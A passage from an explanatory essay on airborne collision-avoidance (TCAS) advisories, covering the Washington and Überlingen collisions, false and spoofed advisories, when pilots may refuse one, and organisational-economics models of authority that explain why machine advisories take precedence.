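The last recommendation could help crews well before a resolution advisory. In the NTSB's reconstruction, a display using ADS-B would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, each time announcing the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B, but ground stations could have relayed it from radar. The pilots would still have had to find the helicopter in the dark, but they would have known where to look and could have started looking before turning onto final approach.

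The board asked for a study of the height limits before any change. That fits the evidence, because simulations of one accident can show that the present limit has a drawback, but choosing a new one requires data from many ordinary landings. Replacing the equipment will also take time. When the report came out in January 2026, no airline was operating ACAS Xa, and no hardware was available for the CRJ fleet. The FAA had stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers could keep producing existing ones indefinitely.

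The FAA acted faster on the airspace. It restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the accident, and on 14 March 2025 it removed the section of the route beside the airport from its charts. It also banned the use of runway 33 during the few helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. The NTSB judged that this went further than its urgent recommendation. These measures address the conflict at Washington but leave the height limit unchanged everywhere else.

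The FAA changed its position on ADS-B reception. In November 2024, it told the NTSB that the existing requirements were adequate. At the board's hearing after the accident, a senior FAA official supported requiring aircraft to receive ADS-B wherever they must transmit it. The NTSB (2026) testified to Congress about the investigation on 12 February.

### False terrain warnings

Terrain warnings take priority on the assumption that they are genuine. Modern terrain systems get the aircraft's position, and partly its height, from satellite navigation. If someone jams or falsifies the signals, the system may place the aircraft near a mountain when it is cruising far above any terrain. It then issues a "pull up" warning, and TCAS switches to traffic advisories only, as it would for a real mountain.

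The false satellite signals disable TCAS even though its own data would still be good. TCAS relies on transponder replies and air pressure, not on satellite signals. ACAS Xa does use positions broadcast by ADS-B, but it checks them against transponder replies and can fall back on those replies if the broadcast is wrong.

Resolution advisories stay blocked for 10 seconds after a warning ends, so a false warning that lasts five seconds blocks them for 15 seconds. At cruising altitude, that is almost half of the 35 seconds' notice an advisory normally gives. If false warnings recur less than 10 seconds apart, resolution advisories do not return.

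Obeying a false terrain warning can create a conflict with another aircraft. Suppose a crew respond to a false "pull up" by climbing at 3,000 feet per minute when another aircraft is 1,000 feet above them. They reach its level in 20 seconds, and their own TCAS gives them no resolution advisory. The other aircraft's TCAS can still issue one, unless that aircraft has a false terrain warning too. Two aircraft in the same area may well be receiving the same false signals, in which case neither crew would get a resolution advisory.

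EASA's certification rules address a related problem by requiring that a failure of the terrain system not disable other protections, such as windshear detection. But a terrain system that acts on a false position has not failed in the ordinary sense, because it is processing its data correctly and issuing a valid command to suppress TCAS.

One remedy would be to let a terrain warning suppress TCAS only if the radio altimeter confirms that the ground is close. That would prevent most false suppressions at cruising height. But it could also allow TCAS to issue a descend advisory as the aircraft approaches a steep mountainside, because the radio altimeter measures only the height above the ground directly below, which may still be thousands of feet. Terrain systems look ahead to warn crews of this danger.

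## Must pilots follow an advisory that may be wrong?

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if they suspect it is false, because they cannot find out in time. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft. TCAS occasionally issues advisories against aircraft that do not exist. Radio interference near Washington produced ten false resolution advisories in the first week of March 2025. TCAS also gives no warning of some real aircraft. In December 2025, an airliner near Curaçao had to stop climbing to avoid a military tanker that its TCAS probably could not detect.

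### Why suspicion is not enough

An advisory is false if it results from a malfunction or from tracking an aircraft that is not where TCAS places it. An unnecessary advisory, by contrast, concerns a real aircraft that would have missed anyway. A false advisory looks and sounds like any other in the cockpit, and the crew have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL states that pilots cannot recognise a false advisory at the time, and expects them to follow it and report it to the controller. Investigators can sometimes determine later whether an advisory was false, using radar recordings, the messages TCAS sent to the ground and the aircraft's flight data.

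Pilots also have little experience to compare an advisory with. Airline data that EUROCONTROL collected show about one resolution advisory per 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights, and one per 1,050 long-haul flights. A short-haul pilot who flies 500 times a year would get one roughly every six years.

The two possible mistakes also carry very different risks. Ignoring a true advisory adds a collision risk a, and following a false one adds a collision risk b. If the chance that an advisory is false is q, following it is safer when (1 − q)a > qb, or equivalently when q < a/(a + b).

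Normally a is much larger than b, because a true advisory concerns an aircraft that is already converging. A false one typically moves the aircraft a few hundred feet, where a collision would require other traffic to be there by chance, and TCAS can still issue an advisory against that traffic. If a were one in 1,000 and b one in 100,000, following would be safer until the chance of a false advisory reached 99 per cent. These values are only illustrative, but they show why a hunch is not enough to justify ignoring an advisory. A pilot who notices something odd might reasonably raise the estimated chance that the advisory is false from 5 to 50 per cent, and should still follow it.

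### When the pilots can see the other aircraft

Seeing the other aircraft is not a valid reason to disobey an advisory, even in clear weather, although it is the reason pilots give most often. The FAA's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* (2008) warns that even the most experienced pilots tend to believe what they see, which it calls dangerous close to other traffic. It recommends simulator training in which a controller's instruction contradicts the advisory, but not a similar exercise with misleading visual cues, although pilots disobey much more often because of what they see than because of what a controller tells them.

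The pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft. They usually search where the TCAS display shows the traffic, but the displayed direction can be off, typically by no more than 5 degrees but sometimes by more than 30. At a range of 5 nautical miles, a 30-degree error puts the symbol about 2.5 nautical miles to one side of the real aircraft. If another aircraft is there, the crew may watch it while the real threat approaches from another direction.

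Even if the pilots have found the right aircraft, they can see only where it is now. Suppose it has no TCAS and is flying level 400 feet above them when their own TCAS issues an advisory to descend. They decide that 400 feet is enough and stay level. If the other aircraft then begins to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, it will reach their altitude in 16 seconds. If the other aircraft does have TCAS, its crew may also change height in response to their own advisory.

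Pilots who doubt an advisory are sometimes right. They may have the correct aircraft in sight, its crew may be keeping clear as agreed, and following the advisory may only disrupt a landing. The rule still applies because pilots who have misjudged the situation can feel just as certain as those who have not. Pilots still need to look outside for aircraft that TCAS cannot detect.

### How TCAS goes wrong

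Some faults leave TCAS silent and others make it issue a misleading advisory:

| Cause | What TCAS does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft has no working transponder | Does not detect it | Silence |
| Its transponder reports no altitude | Gives only a traffic advisory, and only if the TCAS aircraft is below flight level 155 | No resolution advisory |
| Its transponder reports the wrong altitude | Calculates the vertical gap from the wrong figure | Silence or a misleading advisory |
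| TCAS tracks its own aircraft | Issues an advisory against a phantom at the same position and height | Misleading advisory |
| Engineers test a transponder on the ground | May react to the altitude used in the test | Misleading advisory |
| Interference or deliberately false signals | May track a phantom | Misleading advisory |

If another aircraft reports no altitude, TCAS assumes the worst case, that both aircraft are at the same altitude. It issues the traffic advisory later than usual, when a resolution advisory would normally start. It cannot issue a resolution advisory because it cannot determine whether climbing or descending would avoid a collision.

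A wrong altitude is more dangerous because TCAS treats it as correct. Suppose another aircraft, without TCAS, is flying level 300 feet above an airliner, but its transponder reports it 300 feet below. The airliner's TCAS aims for a gap of 600 feet at high altitude, so it tells the crew to climb. After they climb 300 feet, TCAS calculates that the gap is 600 feet, but the real gap is zero. The aircraft would have passed 300 feet apart if the crew had done nothing. The controller cannot correct the mistake because the radar screen shows the same false altitude.

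A wrong altitude can also prevent a needed advisory. If an aircraft at the airliner's own level reports an altitude 1,000 feet lower, TCAS calculates that the two are safely separated and issues no resolution advisory. TCAS may also decode a wrong altitude when two military aircraft with older transponders fly close together, because their replies may overlap. For this reason, only the leader of a standard formation keeps a transponder on.

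An aircraft's TCAS can even track the aircraft itself. An electrical connection normally stops the transponder from answering its own TCAS. If that connection fails, TCAS can interpret the reply as coming from an older transponder on another aircraft at the same position and height. According to EUROCONTROL, crews who follow the resulting advisory may deviate a long way from their clearance. This is probably because the false target climbs and descends with them, so the vertical separation never increases.

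Such an advisory comes without a traffic advisory first, but a genuine one can too, for instance when another aircraft manoeuvres suddenly. An advisory that vanishes without "clear of conflict" does not prove that there was no aircraft, because TCAS may have lost track of a real one.

False advisories caused by tests on the ground are easier to prevent. Engineers checking a transponder may simulate an altitude at which an airliner is flying overhead. They can shield the antenna, connect the test equipment by cable or choose an altitude no airliner would use, such as 60,000 feet or more. Under European guidance, they should also agree on a safe test altitude with the local controller.

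### False advisories near Washington

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts about aircraft that were not there, a month after a collision near the airport killed 67 people.

U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025) described the incidents in a letter based on an FAA briefing. During the first week of March, airliners and Coast Guard aircraft received ten false resolution advisories, and crews made three go-arounds, abandoning the landing and climbing away. The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. It found that the Secret Service had used the equipment outside the agreed limits and without giving notice.

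Senator Ted Cruz blamed the false alerts on a test by the Secret Service and the Navy, on a frequency close to the one TCAS uses. He said they had gone ahead despite a warning from the FAA (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied running such a test on 1 March, according to FLYING Magazine's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

The equipment could still have caused the interference despite that denial. Larsen and Thompson asked whether the Secret Service had activated it for a test or against a suspected drone, and the interference could have been the same either way. Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still described the activity as testing, citing the FAA and Cruz. The FAA's spectrum analysis is good evidence of the source, but the purpose remains disputed.

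One Republic Airways crew had an alert at roughly 1,200 feet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, a height that an airliner on a normal approach would reach about 26 seconds later. An advisory to climb that low means a go-around. This adds work for the crew and controller, but crews train for it, and it takes the aircraft away from the ground.

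A crew could not have told from the cockpit whether an advisory was false, as the advisories that week were, or was warning of a real aircraft. The January collision had shown that a real aircraft could be in the way on an approach to this airport.

### The tanker near Curaçao

On 12 December 2025, JetBlue flight 1112 was climbing out of Curaçao towards New York when a US Air Force refuelling tanker crossed its path. The crew stopped their climb. Rugaber (2025), in *JetBlue flight near Venezuela avoids midair collision with U.S. Air Force tanker*, quotes the pilot's radio report that the tanker was at their altitude with its transponder off. The pilot estimated that it was within 5 miles, "maybe 2 or 3 miles". Two aircraft closing as fast as those at Überlingen would cover 2 nautical miles in ten seconds.

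The controllers confirmed that they could not see the tanker on radar, according to BES Reporter's *Near-collision between passenger aircraft and military plane near Curaçao*. Press accounts do not mention a TCAS alert, and if the transponder was off, TCAS could not have given one. The crew therefore had no instruction from the controllers or TCAS and had to rely on what they could see.

The next day, the pilot of a Falcon 900 private jet reported coming "really close" to a large aircraft after taking off from Aruba. DutchNews.nl's *Second near miss over Dutch Caribbean with US military plane* (2025) adds that the Curaçao aviation authority had issued warnings about unidentified aircraft in its airspace.

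The Curaçao encounter supports keeping a lookout, but not disobeying TCAS. The JetBlue crew saw an aircraft that TCAS had no information about, whereas a crew who ignore an advisory because they can see traffic are rejecting information that TCAS does have. The absence of an advisory is much weaker evidence of safety than an advisory is of danger, because the other aircraft's transponder may be off.

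### Interceptions

Military pilots sometimes approach an airliner deliberately, for example because its crew have stopped answering the radio. An advisory would then be accurate in that a real aircraft is coming very close, but following it could disrupt the interception. The fighter's pilot might also take a sudden climb or descent as a sign of hostile intent.

The procedures deal with this by preventing the advisory. A fighter pilot who wants the airliner's crew to know about the interception turns off altitude reporting but leaves the rest of the transponder on. TCAS can then give a traffic advisory below flight level 155, but no resolution advisory at any height. Controllers can still see the fighter's position on radar, but not its altitude.

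In a covert interception, the fighter pilot turns off all civil transponder modes and the ADS-B position broadcast. The pilot does this well beyond the 14 nautical miles at which TCAS normally begins tracking, so that the airliner's crew receive no alert. The fighter also disappears from civil radar displays, except those that use primary radar, which detects reflections from the aircraft itself. If a fighter cannot turn off altitude reporting separately, its pilot uses this procedure even when secrecy is unnecessary.

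TCAS does not detect such a fighter, just as it did not detect the tanker near Curaçao, but the fighter's pilot knows where the airliner is and has taken over responsibility for avoiding it. If an interceptor leaves altitude reporting on by mistake, the airliner may still receive a resolution advisory. The rule has no exception for interceptions, so the crew must follow the advisory unless they have reason to think that the manoeuvre itself would put them in danger.

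### Deliberately false signals

TCAS does not verify who sent a reply. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the designers of TCAS did not plan for malicious signals, and that a system designed to be safe against accidents may still be vulnerable to an attacker. The study did not test real TCAS units, so it shows a weakness in the design but not what would happen aboard an airliner.

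In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on the newer ACAS X, using its official code and recorded flight paths. False signals triggered an alert in 44 per cent of runs, and the aircraft deviated from their original paths by an average of 590 feet. The design prevented an attacker from steering an aircraft precisely. At the time, the researchers knew of no publicly reported attack on TCAS in service.

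They also summarise an earlier simulator study in which 30 pilots faced attacks on TCAS and other safety systems. The pilots made unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres, abandoned approaches and diverted to other airports. Their workload rose and they came to distrust the affected systems. Crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning were likely to switch it to traffic advisories only, or to standby.

Berges and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern, in which pilots follow an advisory even when they believe the system is "crying wolf" and downgrade it only after repeated malfunctions. At first, then, pilots in these experiments behaved much as the rule requires. It is harder to say what they should do after several false alarms.

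### What "jeopardise" covers

SERA.11014 requires crews to follow an advisory "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". "Doing so" means following the advisory, so the danger has to come from the manoeuvre. A crew who merely believe that an advisory is false cannot use the exception, because a manoeuvre can be unnecessary without being dangerous.

It clearly covers stall, windshear and terrain warnings, which ICAO lists in a note. It must also cover some dangers that trigger no warning, such as a ridge the crew can see in the path of a descent. A failed radio altimeter could create another such danger. According to one sentence in EUROCONTROL's guide, this fault shuts TCAS down, but according to the next, TCAS issues advisories without the usual height limits. If TCAS kept working and advised a descent at 600 feet above the ground, the crew could refuse.

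The exception can also apply to traffic that TCAS cannot detect. If a crew receives an advisory to climb but sees a glider without a transponder just above them, they may decline to climb, though they still must not descend. This differs from seeing the aircraft that caused the advisory and deciding that it will miss.

The exception does not cover delay, extra fuel, an abandoned landing or a controller's contrary instruction, which the next clause of the rule explicitly rejects as a reason to disregard the advisory. EUROCONTROL even advises a turning crew to stop the turn if turning prevents them from reaching the required vertical speed. Stopping the turn may bring them closer to the other aircraft horizontally, but TCAS can then change the advisory.

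The exception can arguably be read more broadly. ICAO's manual on collision avoidance refers to the "safe operation of the flight", which could cover more than danger to the aircraft itself. SERA.11014 does not contain ICAO's sentence preserving the captain's best judgement, but the European guidance on the article does. No list of exceptions can cover every emergency, and the captain may know something that TCAS could not detect and regulators could not have foreseen.

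If best judgement were enough to justify disobeying an advisory, the duty to obey would have little force, since the crews who disobeyed because they could see the other aircraft were also using their best judgement. The sentence makes more sense as protection for captains in situations the advisory does not settle. The JetBlue crew, for example, had to depart from their clearance to climb even though no advisory authorised it. The sentence also supports a captain who refuses a manoeuvre because of a danger not named in ICAO's note, but it is a poor basis for refusing one that is merely unlikely to be needed.

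### Switching to traffic advisories only

After several false advisories, a crew may have reason to switch TCAS to traffic advisories only. Short-haul crews get one advisory per 3,000 flights, so if a crew get three on one approach and neither they nor the controller can find any traffic, the cause is probably a fault or interference. If the fault continues, the chance that the next advisory is false may exceed the 99 per cent in the earlier example. Each unnecessary manoeuvre also adds work and may disturb other traffic. Regulators already allow flights without a working TCAS, normally for up to ten days in Europe and three in German airspace.

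ICAO's manual adds that turning resolution advisories off is better for other aircraft than leaving them on and ignoring them, because the other aircraft's TCAS units can then select either direction.

On the other hand, a crew who switch modes give up the main protection TCAS offers, even though real traffic may still be nearby. Near Washington the interference came from outside the aircraft, so switching modes would have stopped a working unit from issuing resolution advisories in busy airspace. If several crews had switched, two of them could have been on a collision course without either receiving a resolution advisory. Crews could also easily forget to switch back after leaving the area, because the display continues to show traffic. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker may want pilots to turn the system off.

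SERA.11014 permits the switch only for an abnormal procedure or a loss of performance, and ICAO's manual refers to particular in-flight failures specified by the flight manual or the airline. Neither sets a number of suspicious advisories after which a crew may decide for themselves. A confirmed fault with a published procedure is therefore a good reason to switch, but repeated unexplained alerts alone are not enough.

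If their manuals have no procedure for repeated false advisories, crews must follow each new one, even when they have good reason to expect it to be false. Airlines could help by specifying how much evidence of a fault justifies leaving the full mode, and by requiring crews to tell the controller and restore that mode once they leave an area of suspected interference. Similar reports from other crews on the frequency would be evidence of interference, since several aircraft are unlikely to develop the same fault at once.

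## Does the rule rest on information or on trust in machines?

TCAS takes precedence mainly because regulators expect its advisories to be more reliable than any other instruction a crew could follow in the last seconds before a collision. They make this judgement in advance, for one narrow task, so the rule applies even when the controller knows more. General trust in machines explains very little, since the rule also ranks one machine below another.

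### Five possible reasons

Each of these reasons has some force, but none of them fits the whole rule:

| Proposed reason | What would follow if it were the only one | What the rule provides |
|---|---|---|
| Machines judge better than people | Any machine would outrank any person | Captains may refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, and controllers regain authority afterwards |
| TCAS has better information | Crews could disregard an advisory whenever somebody knew more | Crews must follow even an advisory they believe is false |
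| Both crews need a single source | The duty would lapse if the other aircraft had no TCAS | The duty applies to every resolution advisory |
| Engineers have tested TCAS for one task | Precedence would cover only situations like those in the tests | Precedence covers only that task, but includes situations the tests hardly touched |
| There is no time to check | Any source named in advance would do | Crews must follow TCAS rather than the controller |

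The order of precedence makes more sense if each warning takes priority for the danger it measures. A general preference for machines over people clearly doesn't explain it. A terrain warning takes priority over a resolution advisory, although machines produce both. Pilots may not manoeuvre based on a traffic advisory, although it comes from the same TCAS unit and transponder replies as a resolution advisory.

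Neither crew may opt out of a coordinated manoeuvre, because both must take their instructions from a single source. But a crew must also follow an advisory against an aircraft without TCAS, even though only one crew then receives an advisory and there is nothing to coordinate. In that case the duty depends only on the quality of the advisory.

Coordination does not require a central authority either. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, models a company whose division managers each know their own local conditions but must fit their decisions together. A greater need for coordination improves communication between the divisions but worsens it with headquarters, so leaving decisions to the divisions can work better even when coordination is extremely important. Unlike TCAS units, the managers distort what they report in their own interest, but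 two TCAS units can similarly settle on compatible manoeuvres by exchanging messages directly, without a controller.

Crews have too little time in a conflict to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller, so that choice must be settled before the flight. A rule favouring the controller would spare them the decision just as well. The lack of time favours TCAS only because its instructions reach crews faster than a controller's.

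The testing of TCAS best explains why its precedence is so limited. Engineers designed and tested it to prevent collisions by changing vertical speed, and its precedence covers nothing else. But the rule goes slightly further than the tests, because crews must also follow advisories in encounters between three or more aircraft, which the European simulations left out.

### Reliability judged beforehand

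Better information is still the strongest reason for the rule, provided that "better" means better on average. Suppose crews feel sure that 100 out of 10,000 advisories are wrong, and they are right about 20 of them. If a justified refusal gains as much safety as an unjustified one loses, letting crews refuse all 100 does four times as much harm as good. The rule prevents the 80 unjustified refusals by also ruling out the 20 justified ones.

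Whether pilots should have discretion to refuse an advisory depends on how often they are right when they want to refuse, which can't be determined from TCAS's overall success rate. TCAS could be right in 99 per cent of all encounters and still be wrong in most of the cases where pilots object, and discretion would then be safer. However, the evidence on pilots who rely on their own eyes suggests that discretion is less safe.

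Regulators could improve on strict obedience if they found a sign that separated the 20 cases from the 80 before the crew had to act. Stall and terrain warnings are such signs, because they indicate that following the advisory may be dangerous and don't depend on the crew's confidence. A pilot's certainty is a poor sign because it accompanies both good and bad refusals. This is why the rule makes an exception for safety but still requires pilots to follow an advisory that merely seems false.

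A crew who follow TCAS are also relying on human judgment. People wrote the software, studied its performance in millions of simulated encounters and decided when pilots must obey it. They had time to compare many cases, while the crew or controller would have to decide in seconds.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where a manager has the right to decide but a subordinate knows more. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who has not investigated a proposal usually approves it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

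In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one project is so harmful that neither would choose at random. The superior learns which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.

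A superior who keeps formal authority can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, before the cost of investigating. The first term covers the cases where the superior is informed, and the second those where only the subordinate is. A superior who delegates the decision can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB, because an informed subordinate always gets the project he prefers. Keeping authority therefore yields eE(1 − α)B more, which is never negative.

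So if both parties' chances of being informed are fixed, the superior never gains by giving up the right to decide. Delegation can benefit the superior in this model because subordinates whom nobody can overrule have more reason to investigate, and the extra information may outweigh the loss of control. Delegation can also make a job more attractive to subordinates.

Requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories does not improve the advisories. On this model alone, captains should therefore keep the right to decide and accept the advisory whenever they have no better information. TCAS would still have real authority in most encounters, even without a rule.

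The model leaves out two things that justify a binding rule. Aghion and Tirole assume that a superior who investigates learns either everything or nothing, and knows which, but pilots can feel informed and be wrong. Their model also has only one superior, while an encounter may involve two crews, each relying on what the other will do. If one captain keeps the right to overrule an advisory, the other crew's advisory becomes less dependable, even if the captain never uses that right.

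Urgency strengthens the case. In another version of the model, the superior can investigate a proposal before approving it, but every moment of delay reduces the benefit. Let T be the time left and h the chance per second of discovering the best choice. Over a period too short for interest to matter, the superior should approve at once if α/(1 − α) is at least hT.

Vertical separation fits this version well, because a crew that starts a standard manoeuvre one second late loses 25 feet. Suppose that following advisories achieves on average 90 per cent of the separation that a perfectly informed crew would achieve, so that α is 0.9 and α/(1 − α) is 9. With 35 seconds left, checking first is worthwhile only if h is more than 9/35, which means the crew would discover the truth within about four seconds on average. With 15 seconds left, the average would have to be less than two seconds. The 90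 per cent figure is illustrative, but few crews could check another aircraft's position and intentions that fast.

The safety exception also resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. A superior delegates a decision but keeps the power to reverse it, and because reversing it does some harm, the power is worth using only when the stakes are high. A captain who refuses an advisory gives up its protection and may leave the other aircraft with less room than planned. Those risks are worth taking to avoid a mountain, but not to avoid an unnecessary climb.

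In their account of overload, a superior responsible for too many activities has no time to learn about each of them and loses effective control. This also applies to the Zurich control room on the night of the Überlingen collision, where one controller had formal authority over the traffic at two workstations and could not follow both.

### Delegating the decision or asking for a report

A superior who lacks information could also ask the better-informed party for it and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegation and found that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

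Suppose the right decision is a number anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows it, and the adviser wants a decision 0.1 higher. If the adviser has the authority to decide, the decision will always be 0.1 too high, so the squared error will be 0.01.

If the superior decides, they can't trust an exact report, because the adviser would exaggerate it. The adviser can credibly reveal only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The superior then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the adviser has no reason to misreport which side of 0.3 the number is on. The average squared error is about 0.031, three times as large as under delegation. With no report, the superior would choose 0.5 and the average squared error would be 0.083.

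The result depends on several assumptions, set out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026). The adviser knows all the relevant facts, the superior has no private information and cannot verify the report, and both know how far their interests differ. If the adviser observes only one of two important facts, communication may be better than delegation.

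TCAS does not meet the first assumption, because it detects traffic but not terrain, and the crew often know things that are not in its data. Its reports are also not distorted by a conflict of interest. In this theory, an honest report is as good as delegation when interests match perfectly, so a conflict of interest cannot justify giving TCAS precedence over the controller. The need to avoid delay can justify it, because sending the advisory to the controller for a decision would use up much of the time left to act.

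Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. TCAS has no interests of its own, but it is designed only to avoid other aircraft, while the crew want to survive every hazard. These goals usually coincide, but they diverge sharply when the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground, and in those cases the rule lets the pilots refuse the advisory.

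A superior can also delegate but rule out some choices. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory, with a manager and a worker choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations applied. Their interests matched in three situations and clashed in the fourth. If the probability that their interests matched was above 70 per cent, a manager who cared only about expected payoff should have allowed all three projects. Between about 52 and 70 per cent, the manager should have excluded the project the worker preferred in the fourth situation. Below about 52 per cent, the manager should have allowed only one project.

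Managers who delegated set tighter limits as their interests and the workers' diverged. But many managers kept the decision and relied on the worker's message, and how often they delegated was not clearly related to how closely interests matched. Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed, so managers lost less by keeping authority than the simplest theory predicts.

TCAS never orders a turn, and it does not issue descend advisories near the ground, where a wrong descent would do the most harm. These design limits make it safer to require crews to obey, because they rule out some instructions that a crew would have good reason to refuse.

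The captain has the most to lose, but that does not settle who should have the last word. Deimen (2023) examined whether authority should go to the party with more at stake or the one with better information. In that model, a company can be right to give a decision to the better informed of its two divisions, even when the outcome affects the company's payoff less through that division than through the other. TCAS has nothing at stake, but having more at stake does not help a captain predict where another aircraft will be in 20 seconds.

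### When a machine may take over

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether a person should have final authority over automation depends on the circumstances, because people may misread a situation or understand it but run out of time. Many engineers hold that a person must always have final authority. The paper compares machines that warn a person with machines that act. Its examples are cars, so its conclusions apply to aircraft only by analogy.

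In one example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A computer must detect both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. If these two checks fail independently, the chance that automatic braking prevents the accident is the product of their success rates. A warning is less likely to prevent it, because the driver must also respond.

Suppose the computer detects danger 95 per cent of the time and an inactive driver 98 per cent of the time. Automatic braking then prevents about 93 per cent of accidents. If drivers respond in time to 80 per cent of warnings, warnings prevent about 74 per cent of them.

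Automatic braking and warning systems raise false alarms equally often, but unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, while an unnecessary warning is usually only annoying. Inagaki and Sheridan show that automatic braking is better at preventing the accident in question, but that does not make it better overall. Suppose that in a million situations the driver is not braking, that 100 of these are dangerous, and that the computer wrongly classes 1 per cent of the safe ones as dangerous. Automatic braking prevents about 19 more accidents than warnings do, but also brakes needlessly about 9,800 times. It is worth having only if an accident does more than about 500 times the extra harm of one needless braking.

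A resolution advisory falls between a warning and an automatic action. TCAS gives an instruction that the law requires pilots to carry out, which should raise the proportion who respond. But in radar data only about 55 per cent respond correctly after eight seconds, so the legal duty does not ensure a correct response. Linking TCAS to the autopilot brings it closer to automatic action.

In the other example, a driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can block the steering, or it can stiffen the wheel so that a determined driver can still turn it. Blocking prevents more accidents, but it also prevents a safe lane change if the computer is mistaken. In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to act. They were less willing to accept a computer that blocked an action they had chosen, even though the researchers had set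 it up to make no mistakes.

This may help to explain why pilots resist some advisories. An instruction to climb adds a manoeuvre for a crew with no plan of their own, but it feels more like a prohibition to a crew who are already descending on a controller's order or have decided to pass another aircraft by sight. The Tupolev's crew were descending on such an order, so a sound rule could not assume that they would find the advisory as easy to accept as the Boeing's crew did.

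### How scholars have read Überlingen

Weyer and Reineke (2005), in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, treat the accident as a clash between two ways of keeping order. In air traffic control, a central controller has an overview and gives orders. TCAS relies on self-organisation, with aircraft resolving a conflict between themselves without a central decision. Each can work, they argue, but "you cannot do both at once". They also blame the lack of a link between TCAS and the controller.

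American procedures favoured TCAS, while a Russian view favoured the controller. On that view, a controller has a complete picture of the sky and can warn crews five or ten minutes ahead, while TCAS has no backup and cannot detect some aircraft. This account of Russian practice relies heavily on one online author, so it is weak evidence of official policy. The argument is sound for the minutes before a conflict becomes urgent, but not for the last half-minute.

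The two kinds of order can coexist if they apply at different times, as they do under the present rule. The difficulty is the handover, which the controller may not notice. A later article on the accident, *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems*, leaves more room for such combinations and describes aviation as a field experimenting with them.

Weyer and Reineke also describe a paradox of automation. With TCAS, pilots no longer have to work out whether to climb or descend, but they do have to decide whether to believe the system, which may be harder. A strict order of precedence removes most of that second decision by giving more influence to the engineers and regulators who settled the matter in advance. They may learn only from an accident that they overlooked something.

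Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, sees the same development as moving authority both from the ground to the aircraft and from humans to machines. Boy directed PAUSA, a French project on sharing authority in aviation, and wrote about its findings with Grote. The project analysed Überlingen as a problem of several human and machine agents that need a common frame of reference and a clear division of tasks.

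The shift of authority to the aircraft explains the rule better than the shift to machines, because TCAS has fresh data and a direct link to the other aircraft as a result of being on board. Less authority also moved than Boy's description suggests, since controllers still resolve conflicts long before TCAS becomes involved.

Boy attributes the collision to incorrect use of TCAS. Ladkin treats the crews as part of the collision-avoidance system, and on that view it makes little sense to conclude that the system worked and only the people failed.

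Ladkin also compares what the participants could have known after the controller's second order. The controller knew there was no third aircraft but did not know of the advisories. The Tupolev's crew knew of their advisory but had reason to suspect a third aircraft. Only the Boeing's crew were right on both points. Ladkin notes that few methods for coordinating separate computers would allow a participant who necessarily has a false picture of the system, and wants engineers to analyse the consequences.

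In CASTAC's *Why Should I Obey a Machine?*, a social scientist on a NASA project about authority asks why the Tupolev's crew found the controller's order more legitimate than the one from TCAS. The article suggests that they might have followed TCAS if its instruction had come first. It also reports a Russian pilot's remark that a human voice sounds intense and concerned, while a machine's sounds robotic. No evidence from the cockpit confirms either possible explanation. There is good reason for a rule that disregards both the order of the instructions and the tone of the voice, since neither shows which instruction is safer.

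The scholars agree that the crews and the controller lacked a shared understanding of the situation, but they draw different lessons. Weyer and Reineke want better communication and training, and doubt that more automation will help. Boy wants engineers to design air and ground equipment together. Ladkin would not require crews to follow advisories until researchers know when the algorithms fail. That caution is reasonable for encounters that the tests did not cover, but not for ordinary encounters between two aircraft.

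### When information supports precedence

Better information is a good reason to put one source's instruction above another's when these conditions hold:

- **It concerns the danger at hand.** The source measures that danger directly, and its data are fresh enough for the decision.
- **It is reliable where people would disagree with it.** Good average performance is not enough if most objections turn out to be justified.
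- **Checking costs more than it is worth.** Nobody can verify the instruction before delay makes it useless.
- **Others can rely on it.** If safety depends on several parties, each knows which instruction the rest will follow.
- **Its gaps have recognisable signs.** People can tell when the source lacks vital information, without having to trust a hunch.
- **Its authority has an end.** Everyone knows which decisions it covers and who takes over afterwards.

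## When should an AI system defer to a person who knows less?

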